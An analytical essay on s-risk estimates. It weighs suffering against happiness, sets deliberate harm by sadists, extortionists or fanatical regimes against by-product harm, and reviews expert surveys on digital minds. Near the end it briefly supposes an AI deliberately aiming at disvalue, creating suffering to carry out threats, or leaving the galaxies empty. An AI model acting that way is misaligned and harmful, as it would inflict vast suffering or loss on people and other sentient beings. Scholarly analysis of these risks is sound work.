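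An essay by Magnus Vinding for the Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether pleasure extends beyond contentment. Some Epicurean philosophers regard the complete absence of pain as the "limit of pleasure". On this view, hardware built for bliss could at most produce perfectly contented minds, so it makes little sense to call the best pleasure as intense as the worst suffering. Many people would reject this view because music or love seems to add something to an already contented life.

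### How much more suffering matters

Even people who agreed on the units could disagree about their moral importance. Classical utilitarians count a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness equally. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill personally estimates that suffering deserves around 4 to 10 times as much weight, after allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right. This estimate differs from *w*, which also depends on how easy each is to produce. If a unit of each took the same resources to produce, 1% of resources spent on executed threats would cancel out 40–100% of the value of a future that was otherwise a tenth as good as it could be. MacAskill still suspects, though he is far from certain, that work on making good futures better usually deserves higher priority than work on s-risks, partly because he expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they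 create bad things.

Vinding objects that *What We Owe the Future* never shows that happiness can make up for extreme suffering. He finds it reasonable to think that preventing one lifetime of the worst torture is better than creating any number of blissful lives. On this view, *w* is infinite, and any optimised suffering this extreme makes the future bad overall.

MacAskill objects that a person with this view would have to give up a trillion guaranteed lives of bliss to prevent even a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of a single life of suffering. Vinding replies that tiny probabilities cause trouble for many theories, so it is fairer to test the view with torture that is certain to happen. This is a reasonable defence of the view as a claim about value, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do about the distant future, where every choice involves small probabilities of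 extreme suffering.

The weight could also depend on how bad the suffering is. Five newcomers to the subject criticised Brauner and Grosse-Holz's paper as part of a training exercise, and one of them, Aaron, suggested that the happiness needed to make up for suffering could rise towards infinity as the suffering got worse. One formula with this property, invented here for illustration, is

*H* = *s* / (1 − *s*/100)

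where *s* is the amount of suffering and *H* is the happiness that would make up for it. Ten units of suffering require about 11 of happiness, 90 require 900, and 99 require 9,900. No amount makes up for 100. Someone with this view could agree with a classical utilitarian about headaches and disagree completely about torture. Agents that aimed at suffering would try to produce the kind that gets the greatest weight, whereas most by-product harm would be milder.

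Gloor roughly estimates that people should focus on preventing bad futures rather than creating good ones only if they consider preventing extreme suffering 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. This threshold depends partly on how much extreme suffering and happiness he expects the future to contain, and on how easily people could change it. Someone who expected more sadists, or fewer people creating happiness, would set the threshold lower.

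### What people have estimated

There are few published judgements about harmful optimisation, and they answer different questions. MacAskill finds "some reason to think the expected value of the future is positive", but he is judging the whole future, including side effects. A positive expected value is also compatible with a sizeable chance of terrible outcomes.

When a reader asked Gloor for rough probabilities of different types of future, he replied that among extreme outcomes, the good ones "seem a lot more likely", because people would aim for them, while very bad outcomes require things to go wrong in specific ways. For moderately good and moderately bad outcomes, he thought most opinions were defensible. He considers a future of nearly the greatest possible happiness about 40 times less likely than all other futures in which people or machines settle space combined. His own reasoning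 suggested 100 times, but he lowered the figure because other people are more optimistic. He also thinks futures with vast suffering and almost no happiness are very rare. On these estimates, neither extreme is likely, so the expected value depends on how much rarer the worst futures are than the best.

In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, written in September 2024, Buhler calls it "by default very unlikely that any agent would ever sadistically create astronomical disvalue". This judgement covers retributive cruelty, but not extortionists who carry out threats without wanting the harm. He worries that even research on the subject could make such an outcome more likely by drawing attention to the idea. He also warns that the essay may not reflect his current views.

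Buhler's claim is also stronger than it may look because it is about *any* agent. Suppose again that there are a million independent settlements, each large enough to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. For there to be a 99% chance that none of them does so out of sadism, the risk in each must be only about 1 in 100 million. Someone who thought the risk in each was a hundred times higher would consider sadistic disasters likely to happen somewhere, but would still expect them to occupy only a millionth of the territory.

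Stephen Clare's figure of 1 in 30,000 and David Althaus's guess of more than 1% are for different kinds of totalitarian risk, and neither is an estimate of how often regimes will want suffering for its own sake.

The five newcomers who criticised Brauner and Grosse-Holz's paper had agreed in advance to argue against it, but most still gave a probability above 50% that reducing the risk of human extinction is good on average.

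| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reducing extinction risk has positive expected value | 50%, 55% and 85% (three people) |
| Reducing extinction risk from AI does | 95% (one person) |
| Reducing extinction risk from other causes does | 75% (the same person) |
| Reducing extinction risk would, if nothing else changed | 30% (Aaron) |
| Real efforts to reduce extinction risk do, taken together | 75% (Aaron) |

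The person who gave 55% assumed classical utilitarianism. Aaron's two answers differ so much mainly because real efforts to prevent extinction include work on keeping AI under control, which he expects to reduce s-risks as well. None of these figures is a probability that harmful optimisers will exist or control anything, since someone could think human extinction would be better than survival purely because of farm animals.

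The critic who separated AI from other causes did discuss harmful optimisation, and thought that futures in which a powerful AI deliberately pursued something good or bad would contain so much more value or disvalue than others that they would determine the average value of the future. The critic considered deliberate good much more likely, finding it "very hard to imagine" an AI that aimed at disvalue. The difficulty of imagining such an AI is weak evidence against it, since OpenAI's researchers presumably did not imagine that GPT-2 would learn overnight to write what raters disliked most. An AI could also create suffering to carry out a threat.

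Crawford extends his doubts about probabilities to the broader question of whether the future will be good, because a vast number of factors will interact and many are still unknown. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the expected share of resources used for harm could reasonably be anywhere from one in a million to 1%, and *w* could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000. The expected harm would then range from a millionth of the value of the best possible future to ten times that value.

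Crawford also argues that there are many ways for the future to go badly but few ways for it to go well, so altruists with complete control could easily fail. This is a good reason to doubt that they would achieve the best future. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate harm, because a sadist who wanted the worst possible future would also have few ways to achieve it. Many of the futures that are neither the best nor the worst would be mediocre.

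### Deliberate harm compared with side effects

By-product harm is much more certain than optimised harm, since farms and factories already cause it. But Shulman expected computing optimised for other tasks to matter orders of magnitude less, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz took a similar view of sentient tools.

Suppose a given amount of resources produces *k* times as much suffering when an agent uses it to cause suffering as when other agents use it for something else. If harmful agents control only a small share of all resources, they cause more suffering than all other agents cause as a side effect when that share exceeds about 1/*k*. This threshold is about 0.1% if *k* is 1,000 and about one part in a million if *k* is a million.

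Althaus guesses that there is a 1% chance that a fanatical regime holds a fifth of all resources. If it used a tenth of its resources to punish people as painfully as possible, the expected share of all resources used for harm would be 0.02%. Deliberate harm would then cause more expected suffering than side effects if *k* were greater than 5,000. If the regime used only 1% of its resources for punishment, *k* would have to be greater than 50,000. Nobody knows whether real values of *k* would be anywhere near these figures.

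This comparison counts only suffering, but side effects can also be good. Caviola and Saad (2025, *Futures with Digital Minds*) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems with subjective experience. The median expert gave such digital minds a 65% chance of existing by 2100. Many expected that if the first one was a machine-learning system created by 2040, digital minds could together have as much capacity for happiness and suffering as a billion humans within five years of its creation.

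Of the 52 experts who answered a question about how well digital minds would fare overall ten years after the first appeared, 20% expected more suffering than happiness, though the median answer was slightly positive. The experts who explained why things might go badly mostly described by-product harm from painful training, monotonous work and designers who ignored how the systems felt. They also mentioned users who might abuse a digital mind because they did not believe it could feel anything. Hopeful experts thought happy systems might work better, or that the systems could change themselves to avoid suffering.

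Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds important. The question also covered only the first ten years, which may be a poor guide to minds that work in distant galaxies after humans have stopped designing them. Their results do show that people who have thought about the subject disagree about whether the side effects would be good or bad, whereas a sadist's use of resources would clearly be bad.

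Futures that nobody shapes on purpose may not be neutral either. Many people who study wild animal welfare suspect that most wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment, because so many starve, fall ill or are eaten soon after birth. Shulman's evolutionary explanation for intense pain would apply fully to these animals. Their lives could become a large part of the future if space settlers took wildlife with them. Others point out that death by predation is usually brief and that scientists have no good way to compare an animal's pleasures with its pains.

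An AI that was indifferent to everyone might instead leave the galaxies almost empty of feeling. Classical utilitarians would regard this as an enormous loss of possible happiness. Suppose the best possible future has a value of 1, an empty future 0, and a future controlled by a sadist −*w*. If the empty future has a 50% chance and the sadist's a 0.1% chance, and either would replace the best possible future, the expected losses are 0.5 from the empty future and 0.001 × (1 + *w*) from the sadist's. The sadist's is smaller unless *w* is at least 499. For someone who cares only about preventing suffering, the empty future is no loss, and the sadist is the greater danger however small the chance.
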